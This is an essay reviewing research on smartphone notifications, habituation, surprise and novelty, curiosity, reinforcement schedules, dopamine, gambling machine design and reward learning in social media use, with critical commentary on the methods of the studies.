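If notifications matter mainly because they interrupt people, delivering them less often should help. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues tested this with 237 smartphone owners in India in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019). For two weeks, an app delivered their notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or not at all. Participants could still open any app to check for messages, and every evening they answered questions about their day.

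People who received their notifications in three batches a day did best. They unlocked their phones about 37 times a day, compared with 57 in the group with ordinary notifications, and reported less stress, better concentration, a better mood and more control over their phones. But they worried more about missing important notifications, and were just as likely as the others to say they had used their phones more than they wanted to.

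Turning notifications off altogether was much less successful. Compared with people who had ordinary notifications, people who had none felt less interrupted but more anxious, and did not find it easier to concentrate. They unlocked their phones about 46 times a day, which was not significantly fewer.

Fitz and colleagues attribute the benefits of batching to its predictability. They compare ordinary notifications to a slot machine, since both deliver rewards at unpredictable times. Yet hourly batches are as predictable as batches at nine, three and nine, and people who got them differed from the control group only in feeling less interrupted. The long gaps between batches may have helped more than the regular timing. The results also need some caution because the researchers used 28 measures and did not adjust the individual comparisons for how many they made. The overall difference in unlocking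 between the four groups just missed statistical significance (p = .059). The analysis also left out 108 people who started the trial but answered too few surveys.

A later trial, *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), confirms the disappointing part of these results. In this preregistered experiment with 205 people, some turned off their notifications for a week while researchers logged their phone use. They checked their phones as often as before and spent as much time on them. They didn't feel more productive, less distracted or more in control, and they were more afraid of missing out.

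One result of *Beyond the Buzz* seems to conflict with this, because people without notifications felt that their checking had become less habitual. In the Indian study, the group without notifications was also more inclined to say that it checked for specific reasons, although the differences among the four groups on this question were not significant. This is probably because people who no longer hear about new messages have to look for them. One of the people Heitmayer and Lahlou filmed had turned off many of her notifications and said she was hassled less but checked more regularly for anything new. Turning off notifications may therefore replace some absent-minded checks with deliberate ones without changing the total.

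The effect of a longer trial is hard to guess. A week is little time for an old habit to fade, and people who message the participants still expect replies. In an earlier, smaller study that Fitz and colleagues describe, thirty volunteers who went without notifications for a day felt less distracted and more productive, but some were anxious that they could not reply as quickly as others expected. Participants cannot remove this pressure by changing their own phone settings, because it comes from friends and colleagues.

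Notifications can also do some harm when people don't pick up the phone. *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which a notification disrupted people's concentration for about seven seconds. How often people checked their phones and how many notifications they received predicted the disruption better than their total screen time did. The disruption is brief, and a company that counts only visits will not detect it.

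### Suggestions to take a walk

Companies seldom publish experiments on whether their notifications keep working, but health researchers do. One of the most informative is the HeartSteps trial, which tested an app that encourages people to walk. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial, in which 44 adults had the app for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app randomly sent a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to take a short break from sitting, or nothing. It tailored the suggestions to things like the weather and the person's location.

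In this design, called a micro-randomised trial, each person serves as her own comparison up to 210 times. The researchers can compare the steps she takes in the half hour after a suggestion with those she takes in half hours when the app could have sent one but didn't. They can also see whether the difference changes over the weeks. An ordinary trial would have assigned each person to get suggestions or not and compared the two groups at the end.

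Over the whole study, people took an average of about 253 steps in a half hour without a suggestion, and a suggestion added 35, or 14 percent, which just missed statistical significance (p = .06). Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, which was significant, while suggestions to get up and move about had no detectable effect. The effect of suggestions shrank over the six weeks. At the start, a suggestion of either kind added 167 steps, or 66 percent, and a suggestion to walk more than doubled the number of steps.

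Habituation is a natural explanation. When a signal repeats and nothing important follows, people and animals respond to it less and less. Someone who lives beside a railway soon stops noticing the trains. A suggestion to walk that was interesting in the first week may be one more message to swipe away by the fifth. Alternatively, the participants may have been on their best behaviour when the study began, or they may have used up the walks that were easy to fit in.

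A predictable prompt can both build a habit and lead to habituation in the same person, although the two effects seem contradictory. Suppose a woman's phone buzzes at nine o'clock every day. If she usually ignores the buzz, she is practising ignoring it. If she usually answers it, a habit can form, and she may then stop responding to the buzz itself because she already has the phone in her hand by nine.

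A falling response to notifications may therefore mean that the company has lost her attention, or that she now comes without being prompted. The company could find out which by withholding the notification on randomly chosen evenings, much as HeartSteps did, and checking whether she still comes. In HeartSteps, the shrinking difference could mean that people had begun to walk without being told. Habituation is more likely, because the suggestions varied in content and arrived at five different times of day, which gave people little opportunity to link one action to one cue.

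Companies try to counter habituation by varying the wording of their messages, sending fewer of them or letting software choose when to send them. All of these make the prompt less predictable, which may keep people's attention but reduce the regularity that a habit depends on.

### Persuasive design for health

Trials of health apps and activity trackers are mostly encouraging. Laranjo, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Do smartphone applications and activity trackers increase physical activity in adults?*, pooled 28 randomised trials and found an average increase of about 1,850 steps a day, or 0.35 standard deviations. Programmes that sent text messages or adapted to the individual tended to do better. The average increase is far more than the handful of steps that each HeartSteps suggestion added, but it measures the effect of a whole programme, which may include a tracker, a daily goal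 and a weekly report. People who have agreed to wear a tracker for a study may also walk more before it sends them any messages.

It is unclear whether persuasive techniques make mental health apps more effective. *A meta-analysis of persuasive design, engagement, and efficacy in 92 RCTs of mental health apps* (Valentine, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) found that the apps improved people's symptoms by an average of 0.43 standard deviations compared with control groups, so a typical app user ended up better off than about two-thirds of the people without the app. But apps that used more persuasive techniques, such as reminders, rewards and praise, did not help people more, and people did not use them more. Many of the trials did not report use or reported it in different ways, so a modest benefit would be easy to miss. The analysis also compared whole apps that differed in many respects. Trials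 of the same app with and without its reminders would be needed to settle the question.

In the 2026 viewpoint *Future Directions for Behavior Change Support Systems*, Iyengar, Guadagno and colleagues consider personalisation, self-monitoring and social support the most promising ways to keep people using online health programmes. They also acknowledge that few programmes have changed behaviour over the long term, and say it is still unclear why people use persuasive tools less, or find them less persuasive, over time.

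Dropout makes all of these results harder to interpret. Torous, Lipschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout rates in clinical trials of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms*, found that about 26 percent of participants left before the end of a trial. The figure rose to about 48 percent when they adjusted for the likelihood that trials with high dropout go unpublished. If the people who leave are the ones the app wasn't helping, results from those who stay will overstate its benefit. Iyengar and colleagues describe a study in which the people who kept using activity trackers were those who were already motivated, so long use may reflect motivation that the tracker did not create.

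People stop using apps much sooner outside trials, when nobody is paying or telephoning them. In *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, Baumel, Muench and colleagues (2019) studied 93 apps, each installed at least 10,000 times. Only 3.9 percent of the median app's users still opened it after 15 days, and 3.3 percent after 30. Volunteers in Lally and colleagues' study of new habits took a median of 66 days to approach their plateau, so nearly all users of these apps had left before a daily habit had much chance to form.

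Health apps can send the same kinds of notifications as social media apps, to the same phones. Their designers may be less skilled or have less data about each user, but the apps also differ in what their notifications lead to. A reminder to fill in a mood diary opens a page whose contents the user already knows, while a social media notification opens a feed that may contain surprising news about a former colleague.

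## What surprise is and how it draws attention

Critics of persuasive technology often say that feeds hold people's attention through "surprise", which can mean several things. The news in a post can be improbable, which researchers measure as surprisal. It can change what the reader believes, which they measure as Bayesian surprise. It can also be something the reader has not come across before, which they call novelty. A post saying that an accountant has joined a circus has all three properties for a former colleague who had not heard the news, but many posts have only one.

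Specialists have not settled on a single definition of surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions. Some, such as surprisal, measure how badly a prediction failed, while others, such as Bayesian surprise, measure how much the observer learned. Others account for the observer's confidence or estimate how likely it is that the world has changed.

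### Two measures of one good post

The surprisal of an event x is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the observer gave the event beforehand. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with a probability of one in eight has 3 bits, and an event she was certain of has none.

Suppose a woman has just installed an app. She thinks its feed is equally likely to be dull, with 10 percent good posts, or lively, with 50 percent. The first post she sees is good. She gave this a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, so its surprisal is 1.74 bits.

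She also learns something about the feed. Good posts are five times as common in a lively feed as in a dull one, so by Bayes' theorem her belief that the feed is lively rises from 50 percent to 0.25/0.3, or 83 percent. Bayesian surprise measures the size of this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

BS = Σ P(M|D) · log₂[P(M|D) / P(M)]

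M stands for each hypothesis in turn (dull or lively), P(M) is her belief before the observation D, and P(M|D) is her belief after it. For the first post, the sum is 0.833 × log₂(0.833/0.5) + 0.167 × log₂(0.167/0.5) = 0.61 − 0.26 = 0.35 bits.

According to *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, surprisal is the sum of Bayesian surprise and the uncertainty that remains after the observer updates her beliefs. In the example, 1.39 of the 1.74 bits are remaining uncertainty, because even someone who knew that the feed was lively could not predict the next post.

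If the next two posts are also good, their surprisal is 1.21 and 1.05 bits, while their Bayesian surprise is only 0.12 and 0.03 bits. By then she is 99 percent sure that the feed is lively. Each later post still has a surprisal of about 1 bit, like a coin toss, but hardly any will change her opinion of the feed.

This calculation counts only her beliefs about the feed. A post about an old friend may also change her beliefs about him a great deal, so the amount of Bayesian surprise depends on which beliefs the researcher includes. Nobody has a list of everything a user believes, so the measure is much easier to use in a laboratory than on a real feed.

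An event can be very rare without changing a belief. Suppose that one post in a thousand is about sheepdog trials, in dull and lively feeds alike. Such a post has a surprisal of about 10 bits, but it gives a user no reason to change her mind about whether her feed is dull or lively.

Television static shows how an improbable event can stop being surprising. In *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, Baldi (2002) asks why static, the most boring thing on television, contains the most information by the usual measure. If a screen has 10,000 pixels and each is black or white at random, every frame has a surprisal of 10,000 bits. When the static first appears, it is also surprising in the Bayesian sense, because it changes what the viewer believes. She might now suspect a storm, an earthquake, a military coup or a child playing with the controls. After a few seconds she expects static, so new frames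 no longer change her beliefs, even though each is as improbable as the first.

Baldi also calculated that in simple cases, such as learning how often a coin lands heads, Bayesian surprise shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations so far. The hundredth observation is about a tenth as surprising as the tenth. (Baldi's formula swaps the old and new beliefs, which would give the first good post 0.42 bits instead of 0.35.) If Bayesian surprise were all that held people's attention, they would soon lose interest in a feed whose general character they had learned, unless its posts kept changing their beliefs about something else.

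### New but expected

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, distinguish the two: a person has to check something against her memory to recognise it as novel, whereas she is surprised when what she observes conflicts with what she expected. She may be surprised to meet an old friend in a foreign airport, though neither the friend nor the airport is new to her.

*Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which something can be new without being surprising. A man comes home to find the fridge missing because his flatmate has sent it away for repair. If nobody told him, he is surprised. If he knew about the repair, the kitchen without a fridge is still new to him, but it does not surprise him. Most of a feed is also new but unsurprising. When a friend on holiday posts photographs of a beach, the user has never seen them before,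 but they are exactly what she expected.

### Where people look

The best-known evidence that surprise attracts attention is a 2005 eye-tracking experiment, reported in Itti and Baldi's *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*. Eight people watched selections from 50 video clips, which totalled about 25 minutes and included crowded streets by day and night, video games, news, sport and commercials. Four people watched each clip while a camera tracked their right eye. Itti and Baldi analysed 10,192 saccades, which are quick jumps of the eye from one place to another.

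They then tested six computer programs that predicted where the eye would land by scoring every part of the screen from moment to moment. Three scored small patches of still images, one by how much the brightness varied, one by how many edges the patch contained, and one by how disordered it was. A fourth measured motion, and a fifth measured saliency, which is how much a patch stands out. The sixth measured Bayesian surprise, which is how far each new frame changed the program's estimate of what a patch looked like. It used 72 simple detectors for features such as colour, orientation and movement.

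For every saccade, Itti and Baldi compared each program's score at the place where the eye landed with its score at a random place on the screen. A good program should give the two places very different scores. All six programs did better than chance, but surprise did best, nearly 20 percent better than saliency and 60 percent better than the best of the programs for still images. A light that blinks steadily against a still background, for example, remains salient but is surprising only for a moment.

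Over 72 percent of saccades (quick shifts of gaze) went to places that were more surprising than average. The share rose to 76 percent when at least two viewers looked at the same place at once, 80 percent when at least three did, and 84 percent when all four did. People looking at random would probably have looked at such places less than half the time, because only a few parts of the screen were very surprising at any moment.

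Some of this advantage may arise because people tend to look at the middle of a screen, where camera operators usually put the action, while Itti and Baldi chose their random places from the whole screen. This could make every program that responds to action look more accurate than it is, but it does not explain why surprise did better than motion. A prediction based on where the other three viewers were looking did better than all six programs. The viewers evidently shared reasons for looking at something, perhaps a face or a ball, that low-level surprise did not capture.

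Itti and Baldi point out that their program takes no account of what viewers know or believe about the scene. It would treat the words "joined a circus" as dark marks on a light background. The result therefore applies to flashing banners, sudden movement and videos that play automatically, but has little bearing on whether people find a post interesting. Itti and Baldi suggest that surprise could help in designing advertisements. The viewers could choose where to look but had not chosen the clips, and nobody measured whether surprising clips kept them watching longer or made them want to come back.

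### Surprising facts

Surprise about meaning is harder to calculate. In *Human Perception of Surprise*, Chhibber, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked 106 people recruited online which facts about a topic surprised them, then compared the answers with the scores of two computer programs. One program used Wikipedia to find facts that put something in an unlikely category, such as furry fandom in the category of human-animal hybrids.

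That program's scores were only weakly related to people's judgments, with a correlation of 0.27. People found about half of its higher-scoring facts surprising, compared with about a quarter of the lower-scoring ones. People's prior knowledge mattered far more, since they were seldom surprised by a fact they had heard before. Some were also not surprised by unfamiliar facts that fitted their assumptions. When they read that a magazine had named Sandra Bullock the most beautiful woman of 2015, some remembered the issue and others thought the magazine was right.

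The programs in this experiment had no information about individual readers. A company that has recorded what someone has read and whom she used to work with has a better chance of surprising her, though Chhibber and colleagues did not test this.

### Wanting to know

People feel surprise only after they have seen something, so surprise alone cannot explain why they scroll to a post they have not seen. Curiosity is a more likely explanation. *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes it as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in what they know. In this account, curiosity is more like hunger than a love of learning. It is intense and brief, it goes with impulsive behaviour, and satisfying it is often disappointing.

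The woman who reads about the accountant may wonder what he does in the circus and open the comments to find out. Surprise has made her curious, but her curiosity lasts only until she has the answer. If she learns that he keeps the books, she may wish she had not bothered. Such curiosity better explains why she taps again or stays another minute than why she returns the following evening.

People will give up time or money to satisfy their curiosity about things that are no use to them, according to *The demand for and avoidance of information*. They also avoid information on questions they dislike thinking about. A notification that hints at news of a former partner could therefore bring one person back to an app at once but keep another away for a week.

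*Urges now, interests later* distinguishes information people have an urge to see from information that interests them. In its experiments, people choosing for the present leaned toward what they had an urge to see, and they tend to put off what interests them. This gives sources that compete for attention a reason to be sensational, even if their audience would rather have read something else. A nudge based on the theory reduced the effect but did not remove it.

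### Neither too simple nor too complex

More surprise does not always mean more attention. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed babies of seven and eight months a series of animated boxes. Each box rose and fell repeatedly, sometimes revealing a toy behind it. Some boxes revealed a toy nearly every time, some hardly ever did, and the rest were in between. The animation continued until the baby looked away for more than a second.

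Kidd and colleagues calculated the surprisal of each event from what the baby had already seen happen at that box. If a rattle has appeared ten times in a row, its eleventh appearance has a low surprisal, while its absence has a high surprisal. Babies were most likely to look away after events that were very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away when the surprisal was about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 42 percent.

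The effect in this experiment was small and only just significant (p = .049). For each standard deviation of squared surprisal, a baby's chance of looking away rose by about 5 percent. In a second experiment, in which toys popped out of three different boxes, the increase was between 31 and 43 percent, depending on how Kidd and colleagues modelled the babies' expectations.

These results are compatible with Itti and Baldi's finding that viewers preferred the more surprising parts of the screen, because the two experiments measured different things. Itti and Baldi recorded where people looked next while they were watching, and Kidd and colleagues recorded when babies stopped watching. A surprising event can draw people's gaze even if a long run of such events would drive them away. The babies' results also concern surprisal, which stays high for events that nobody could learn to predict. Kidd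 and colleagues suggest that babies look away from such events because they have little to gain from watching them.

*Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites similar findings in older children, and in adults who preferred images of medium complexity. The figure of 1.25 bits comes from toys behind boxes and can't be taken as a target for posts in a feed, where the right level would depend on what each user had learned to expect. The preference suggests why a feed of only startling posts might tire people, and why the circus post benefits from the holiday photographs around it.

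### Searching for something new

Xu and colleagues studied what people do when they have to search, rather than just look at a screen. Twelve participants tried to reach a goal picture, moving from one picture to the next by clicking on one of four grey discs below it. They received no sign of progress. Clicking at random would have taken about 10,000 clicks, but the participants reached the goal for the first time after an average of 118.

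To explain this, Xu and colleagues gave each picture a novelty score:

N = −log[(C + 1) / (t + 11)]

C is the number of times the participant has encountered the picture, t is the number of clicks so far, and 11 is the number of pictures, including the goal. The formula resembles the one for surprisal, but it depends only on how often a picture has appeared, whereas surprise in their model also depends on the previous picture and on which disc the participant clicked. The participants had seen all the pictures before they started, so novelty here means rarity.

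People's early choices fitted a search for novel pictures better than a search for surprising or uncertain ones. Surprise became important later, when the researchers secretly swapped two of the pictures after participants had reached the goal five times. People adapted quickly, and the model could reproduce this only if surprising events made them learn faster. Novelty thus seems to have influenced where people went, while surprise affected how much they learned from what happened there. The result is promising but not secure, because the study had only twelve participants, all doing the same puzzle.

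A larger experiment supports the part about novelty. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a similar maze of pictures for 57 people and added an area that worked like a television with endless channels. Participants could enter this area, a set of 50 pictures, from one point in the maze. At each picture, two of the three discs led to another of the 50 at random, and the third led back to the main path. The area never contained any money. Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the maze always led each participant to the same one.

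Participants whose goal was worth 2 francs had good reason to look for a better one. They spent more time among the random pictures than the others did, and their searches did not get shorter from the second round to the fifth. But some participants who already had the 4-franc goal, the best available, also went back to the random pictures. They do not seem to have been lost, since 30 of the 57 participants correctly drew the whole path toward the goal when the researchers asked for a map afterwards.

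Someone looking only for information would have given up on the random pictures once she understood that they were random. A computer model based on novelty-seeking matched people's choices better than models based on seeking information or surprise. By the fifth round it predicted more than 60 percent of their clicks, compared with 33 percent by chance. The random area had so many pictures that each one remained fairly rare, so the model kept favoring that area long after there was nothing left to learn there.

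Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this to endless scrolling. The comparison is apt because a feed also has far more items than anyone can get used to, and the user is free to leave. But it is limited because the participants were mostly young people who had answered an advertisement on a Swiss campus, and they lost only time by wandering. The model has about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers consider it a good summary of what people did but are not sure that it describes how people think.

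Brain imaging suggests why people might seek novelty for its own sake. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, participants chose among pictures to win rewards, and their choices suggested that they initially added a bonus to the value of unfamiliar pictures. This bonus correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, which also responds to reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. Novelty may therefore be one of the rewards that help habits form.

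### Headlines that hold something back

Publishers can test the effect of curiosity outside the laboratory by giving the same article different headlines and counting the clicks. A curiosity headline creates an information gap ("You'll never guess what this accountant did next"), while a summary headline reports the news ("Accountant leaves firm to join circus"). If curiosity works as simply as many designers assume, the curiosity headline should get more clicks.

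Headlines meant to arouse curiosity often do not attract readers better than headlines that summarize the article. *The curiosity effect* describes a laboratory experiment and a field test on the websites of nine local newspapers. In the laboratory, people thought summary headlines gave them more adequate information, so they expected a clearer article and were more inclined to engage with it than with articles under some of the curiosity headlines. Readers on the newspapers' websites also preferred to click on summary headlines.

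In other experiments, curiosity headlines have done better. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, note that results conflict in both the laboratory and the field, and propose to reconcile them with a theory based on how concrete a headline is. This seems promising, because a reader needs to know something already to notice a gap in her knowledge. The headline about "this accountant" could refer to any of several million people, while the plain summary might make a former colleague wonder whether it is about the man she worked with. A reader who has clicked on many vague headlines may also have learned that the answer is usually dull.

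Even if curiosity headlines had clearly done better, that would have shown only that people open such articles. Readers may close them after one sentence and trust the newspaper less the next day.

### New messages in a step counter

The most direct evidence on how novelty affects later use comes from *How do we engage with activity trackers?* (Gouveia, Karapanos and Hassenzahl, 2015), a study of Habito, an app that measured how far people walked. The researchers put the app in Google's app store and recorded its use for ten months. 256 people installed it voluntarily and without payment, and 97 of them used it for more than a week.

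Habito displayed short messages from a stock of 91. Some contained information, for example that the user had burned off the equivalent of five cheeseburgers, and others contained suggestions, such as walking during phone calls. Karapanos and Gouveia (2026) recall in *Contrasting Perspectives on Engagement Across Three Digital Behavior Change Interventions* that they got the idea partly from research on checking habits by Oulasvirta and his colleagues, and wanted to see whether new messages would keep people coming back to the app.

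About a third of the 2,737 sessions included a message that the user had not seen before. These sessions lasted a median of 15 seconds, compared with 7 seconds when the message was familiar. When the message was new, users were also more likely to swipe to further messages, and they reopened the app after a median of 13 minutes instead of 21.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Gouveia and colleagues do not report that they assigned new and familiar messages at random. The stock of messages was limited, so users would have seen most of the new ones in their first weeks, when they were also most enthusiastic about the app. Quick glances at the day's total also rose from 45 percent of sessions in the first week to 73 percent in the twelfth. The eight-minute gap is small compared with how widely the times between sessions varied. Returning after 13 minutes is also very different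 from having a habit of opening the app every evening, and all 256 people had stopped using it by the end of the ten months.

New messages also had no detectable effect on walking, although they held people's attention for a few seconds longer than familiar ones. After seeing a new message, people did not start their next walk any sooner or go any further than after a familiar one.

The content of the messages made more difference. When users saw only suggestions, their sessions lasted a median of 7 seconds, compared with 13 seconds when they saw only information, and they took longer to open the app again. But they started their next walk after 29 minutes instead of 38, and walked 359 metres instead of 203. A developer who chose messages by session length would therefore have dropped the suggestions, even though users walked more when they saw them.

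## Why unpredictable rewards keep people responding

Many posts in a feed are dull, and users can't tell when the next good one will come. Critics of persuasive technology often say this uncertainty keeps people scrolling, and they cite Skinner's experiments. The largest published collection of these experiments is *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957), which covers more than 70,000 hours of recordings and about a quarter of a billion responses, mostly by pigeons.

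According to a foreword to the book, the research began because Skinner, who made his own food pellets, was about to run out one Saturday afternoon around 1930. Instead of giving a rat a pellet every time it pressed the lever, he gave one only for the first press after a minute had passed. To his amazement, the rats pressed more.

A schedule of reinforcement is a rule that determines which responses earn a reward. On a ratio schedule, the reward depends on how many times the animal has responded. On an interval schedule, the animal is rewarded for its first response after a certain amount of time has passed. Either kind can be fixed or variable. A pigeon on a fixed-ratio schedule of 210 gets grain after every 210 pecks. On a variable-ratio schedule with the same average, it might get grain after 40 pecks and then have to peck another 350 times for more.

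Skinner's *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957) describes how pigeons respond to different reward schedules. On a fixed-ratio schedule, which rewards them after a set number of pecks, pigeons peck fast but usually pause after each reward, when the next one is furthest away. On a fixed-interval schedule, where they can earn grain every ten minutes, they hardly peck at first and speed up as the time approaches. When the next reward could come at any moment, no time is better than another for a break, so variable schedules produce steadier responding than fixed ones. Macmillan's *Intermittent reinforcement schedules* summarises this pattern and adds that ratio schedules produce faster responding than interval ones. A variable-ratio schedule, which gives rewards after an unpredictable number of responses, therefore makes animals respond both fast and steadily.

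Pigeons peck faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules because pausing on a ratio schedule brings the reward no closer. On an interval schedule, by contrast, a reward becomes more likely the longer the bird waits, so pecks that follow a pause often succeed. Ferster and Skinner tested this explanation by rewarding pigeons on a variable-interval schedule only for pecks that followed a pause of about three seconds. The birds slowed down immediately. When the researchers rewarded only pecks in rapid bursts, the birds sped up.

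Skinner called the variable-ratio schedule "the heart of all gambling devices and systems". He added that animals will keep responding even when this uses more energy than the food supplies.

Animals that have earned only occasional rewards are also slow to stop responding when the rewards end. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement effect, and *Resistance to Extinction* describes it as a general result. One explanation is that the animal cannot easily tell that anything has changed. Suppose one woman finds a message every time she opens an app, and another finds one at random on a tenth of her visits. If the messages stop for both, the first woman notices on her next visit. The second expects to find nothing nine times out of ten, so an empty inbox has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits. Even if messages were still coming at the old rate, she would have a 12 percent chance of finding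 none on twenty visits in a row.

This explanation does not require the second woman to enjoy the uncertainty or to have formed a habit. Rewards that are predictable but rare can also produce great persistence. One of Skinner's pigeons had worked for a long time on a fixed schedule of one reward per 900 pecks. After the researchers disconnected the food, it pecked 73,000 times in four and a half hours, more than four pecks a second.

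### What prediction errors leave unexplained

Skinner described what animals did and avoided speculating about what went on inside them. Later theories explain learning by the reward prediction error. In the simplest version, the learner makes two calculations after each attempt:

error = r − V

new V = V + α × error

Here r is the reward, V is the reward the learner expected, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one result changes the expectation. In *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, Cesarano (2026) traces such rules to the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning.

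Suppose that the learning rate α is 0.2, the expected reward V starts at 0 and every attempt earns a reward of 1. The first prediction error is 1, so V rises to 0.2. The second is 0.8, so V rises to 0.36. After twenty rewards V is 0.99 and the error is almost zero, so further rewards barely change V.

Now suppose only half of the attempts, chosen at random, earn the reward. V rises toward 0.5 and then fluctuates around it. The error is about +0.5 when the reward comes and about −0.5 when it doesn't, so the errors average zero but never disappear.

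Prediction error, the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward she expected, explains how she learns what to expect, but something else has to explain why uncertainty would attract her. A popular explanation is that unpredictable rewards are compelling because each one is a pleasant surprise, but each failure is also a disappointment. If a reward worth 1 arrives half the time, she learns to expect 0.5, so the surprises and disappointments are equally large, and the gamble is worth exactly as much to her as a certain 0.5. Someone who valued rewards this way would not care whether every post in her feed was fairly good or half were excellent and half were worthless.

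Unpredictable rewards may keep people responding by holding their attention. In some models, the learning rate depends on the size of recent prediction errors, whether positive or negative. When a reward is certain, the errors shrink and the learner stops paying attention to it, but when it comes half the time, the errors stay at about 0.5 in size and the learner has reason to keep watching. Cesarano keeps the size of recent errors separate from the prediction error itself, because a person may pay close attention to an unreliable source without valuing it more.

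### Dopamine, wanting and liking

Prediction errors became prominent in discussions of phones because of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine cells in monkeys and found a pattern much like the learning rule. As Cesarano describes it, the cells fire more than usual when a reward is better than expected, at their normal rate when it is fully expected, and less than usual when an expected reward does not arrive. A signal that reliably precedes a reward can also make the cells fire more, as a phone's buzz might.

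In 2003, Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz reported a second kind of activity, which depended on uncertainty. Monkeys saw signals that predicted juice with different probabilities. While a monkey waited to find out whether it would get juice, the cells' activity gradually increased, and the increase was largest when the chance was one half. In *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* (2025), the philosopher Lorenzo Manuali notes that activity was also greatest when the possible rewards varied most in size, and uses this as part of the case that uncertain rewards make an activity more addictive. Cesarano thinks the uncertainty signal is more like the measure of attention than like a prediction error.

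Dopamine's general role is also less settled than popular accounts suggest. Cesarano cites evidence that dopamine cells differ from one another and that some of their activity may regulate how vigorously an animal acts. In a rival theory, dopamine helps animals learn which events cause which.

Evidence from people using social media is thin. In *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and the brain, Niazi (2026) identifies one study of adolescents as the most direct evidence on how the brain responds to likes. When participants used a simulated version of Instagram, photographs with many likes produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, than photographs with few. The study compared only the number of likes, so it does not test whether unpredictable likes are more exciting than predictable ones.

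Many researchers also distinguish between wanting a reward and liking it. According to incentive sensitisation theory, addictive drugs make the brain respond increasingly strongly to things associated with the drug, so the urge to take it grows even if the pleasure doesn't. Someone might similarly feel a strong urge to check a feed she no longer enjoys. The Londoners who unlocked their phones, opened a few apps and put the phones down again might have wanted to check them without enjoying it, although habit would explain their behaviour equally well.

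Manuali suggests that uncertainty increases wanting through "incentive hope", meaning that animals facing uncertain rewards behave as if they hoped for them. Evolution may have favoured persistence because an animal that gave up after a few failures would often have starved. The theory is only that animals try harder once they are in an uncertain situation, not that they seek out uncertainty, so it would help to explain why a user keeps scrolling but not why she opened the app.

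### Machines built for gambling

Gambling machines are the best-documented case of companies designing rewards to be unpredictable. Much of what outsiders know about how people play them comes from the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, who did fieldwork among gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas. Manuali relies heavily on her account.

Schüll describes how designers packed more rewards into less time. Older slot machines paid out on one line of symbols. Later ones let players bet on several lines at once, which gave them a better than even chance of winning something on each spin. Video poker machines let people play two or three hands at once. Players also learned almost immediately whether they had won, and could then bet again.

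A slot machine player can win on one line and still lose money on the spin. If she stakes 50 credits across several lines and gets 25 back, she has lost 25 credits, but the machine flashes its lights and plays the sounds of a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. Manuali cites experiments in which these losses caused bodily reactions similar to those caused by real wins, and led players to overestimate how often they had won. In terms of the learning rule, the machine can make the reward r seem larger than it is.

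The evidence is less clear for near misses, in which the reels stop just short of a winning combination. A near miss pays nothing, so under the learning rule it counts the same as any other loss. It could still encourage a player who believes she is getting closer, as she reasonably might in a game of skill such as archery. Some laboratory experiments have found that near misses make people want to continue, while others have found no effect on how long they play. Designers' use of near misses shows that they expected the technique to work, but this is much weaker evidence than a difference in how people play.

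Lottery prizes are at least as unpredictable as slot machine prizes, yet gambling researchers place lotteries at the least intense end of the range and video slots and video poker at the most intense end. Lottery players may wait days for a result, while slot players wait seconds. An unpredictable reward evidently has a much stronger hold on people when they can try again immediately.

Schüll found that the heaviest players played to reach "the zone", an absorbed state in which they felt safe and certain, so uncertainty may not be what they were looking for. The payouts were unpredictable, but the machine produced this state reliably. Manuali concludes that a machine can combine uncertain rewards with a dependable mood, which may also be true of a familiar app with changing content.

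### Do likes make people post sooner?

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) used data from real users to test the comparison between social media and Skinner's experiments. They treated each post as a lever press and each like as a reward, and studied how long people waited before posting again.

In one model of social media posting, a person weighs the effort of posting in quick succession against the likes they miss by waiting. In a simple version, waiting τ hours between posts takes C/τ in effort and means missing R × τ likes, where C sets how much effort quick posting takes and R is the average rate at which likes come in. The sum of the two is lowest when τ = √(C/R), so someone whose rate of likes quadruples should wait half as long. The model assumes that people adjust their pace gradually, using prediction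 errors, rather than doing this calculation.

Lindström and colleagues applied the model to 2,039 Instagram users and 2,127 members of forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, with more than a million posts in total. They compared it with one in which each person posts at a steady average pace, regardless of likes. The learning model was better for about 70 percent of the Instagram users. When the estimated rate of likes was high for that person, the wait between Instagram posts was about 18 percent, or roughly eight hours, shorter. On the forums it was 8 to 18 percent shorter.

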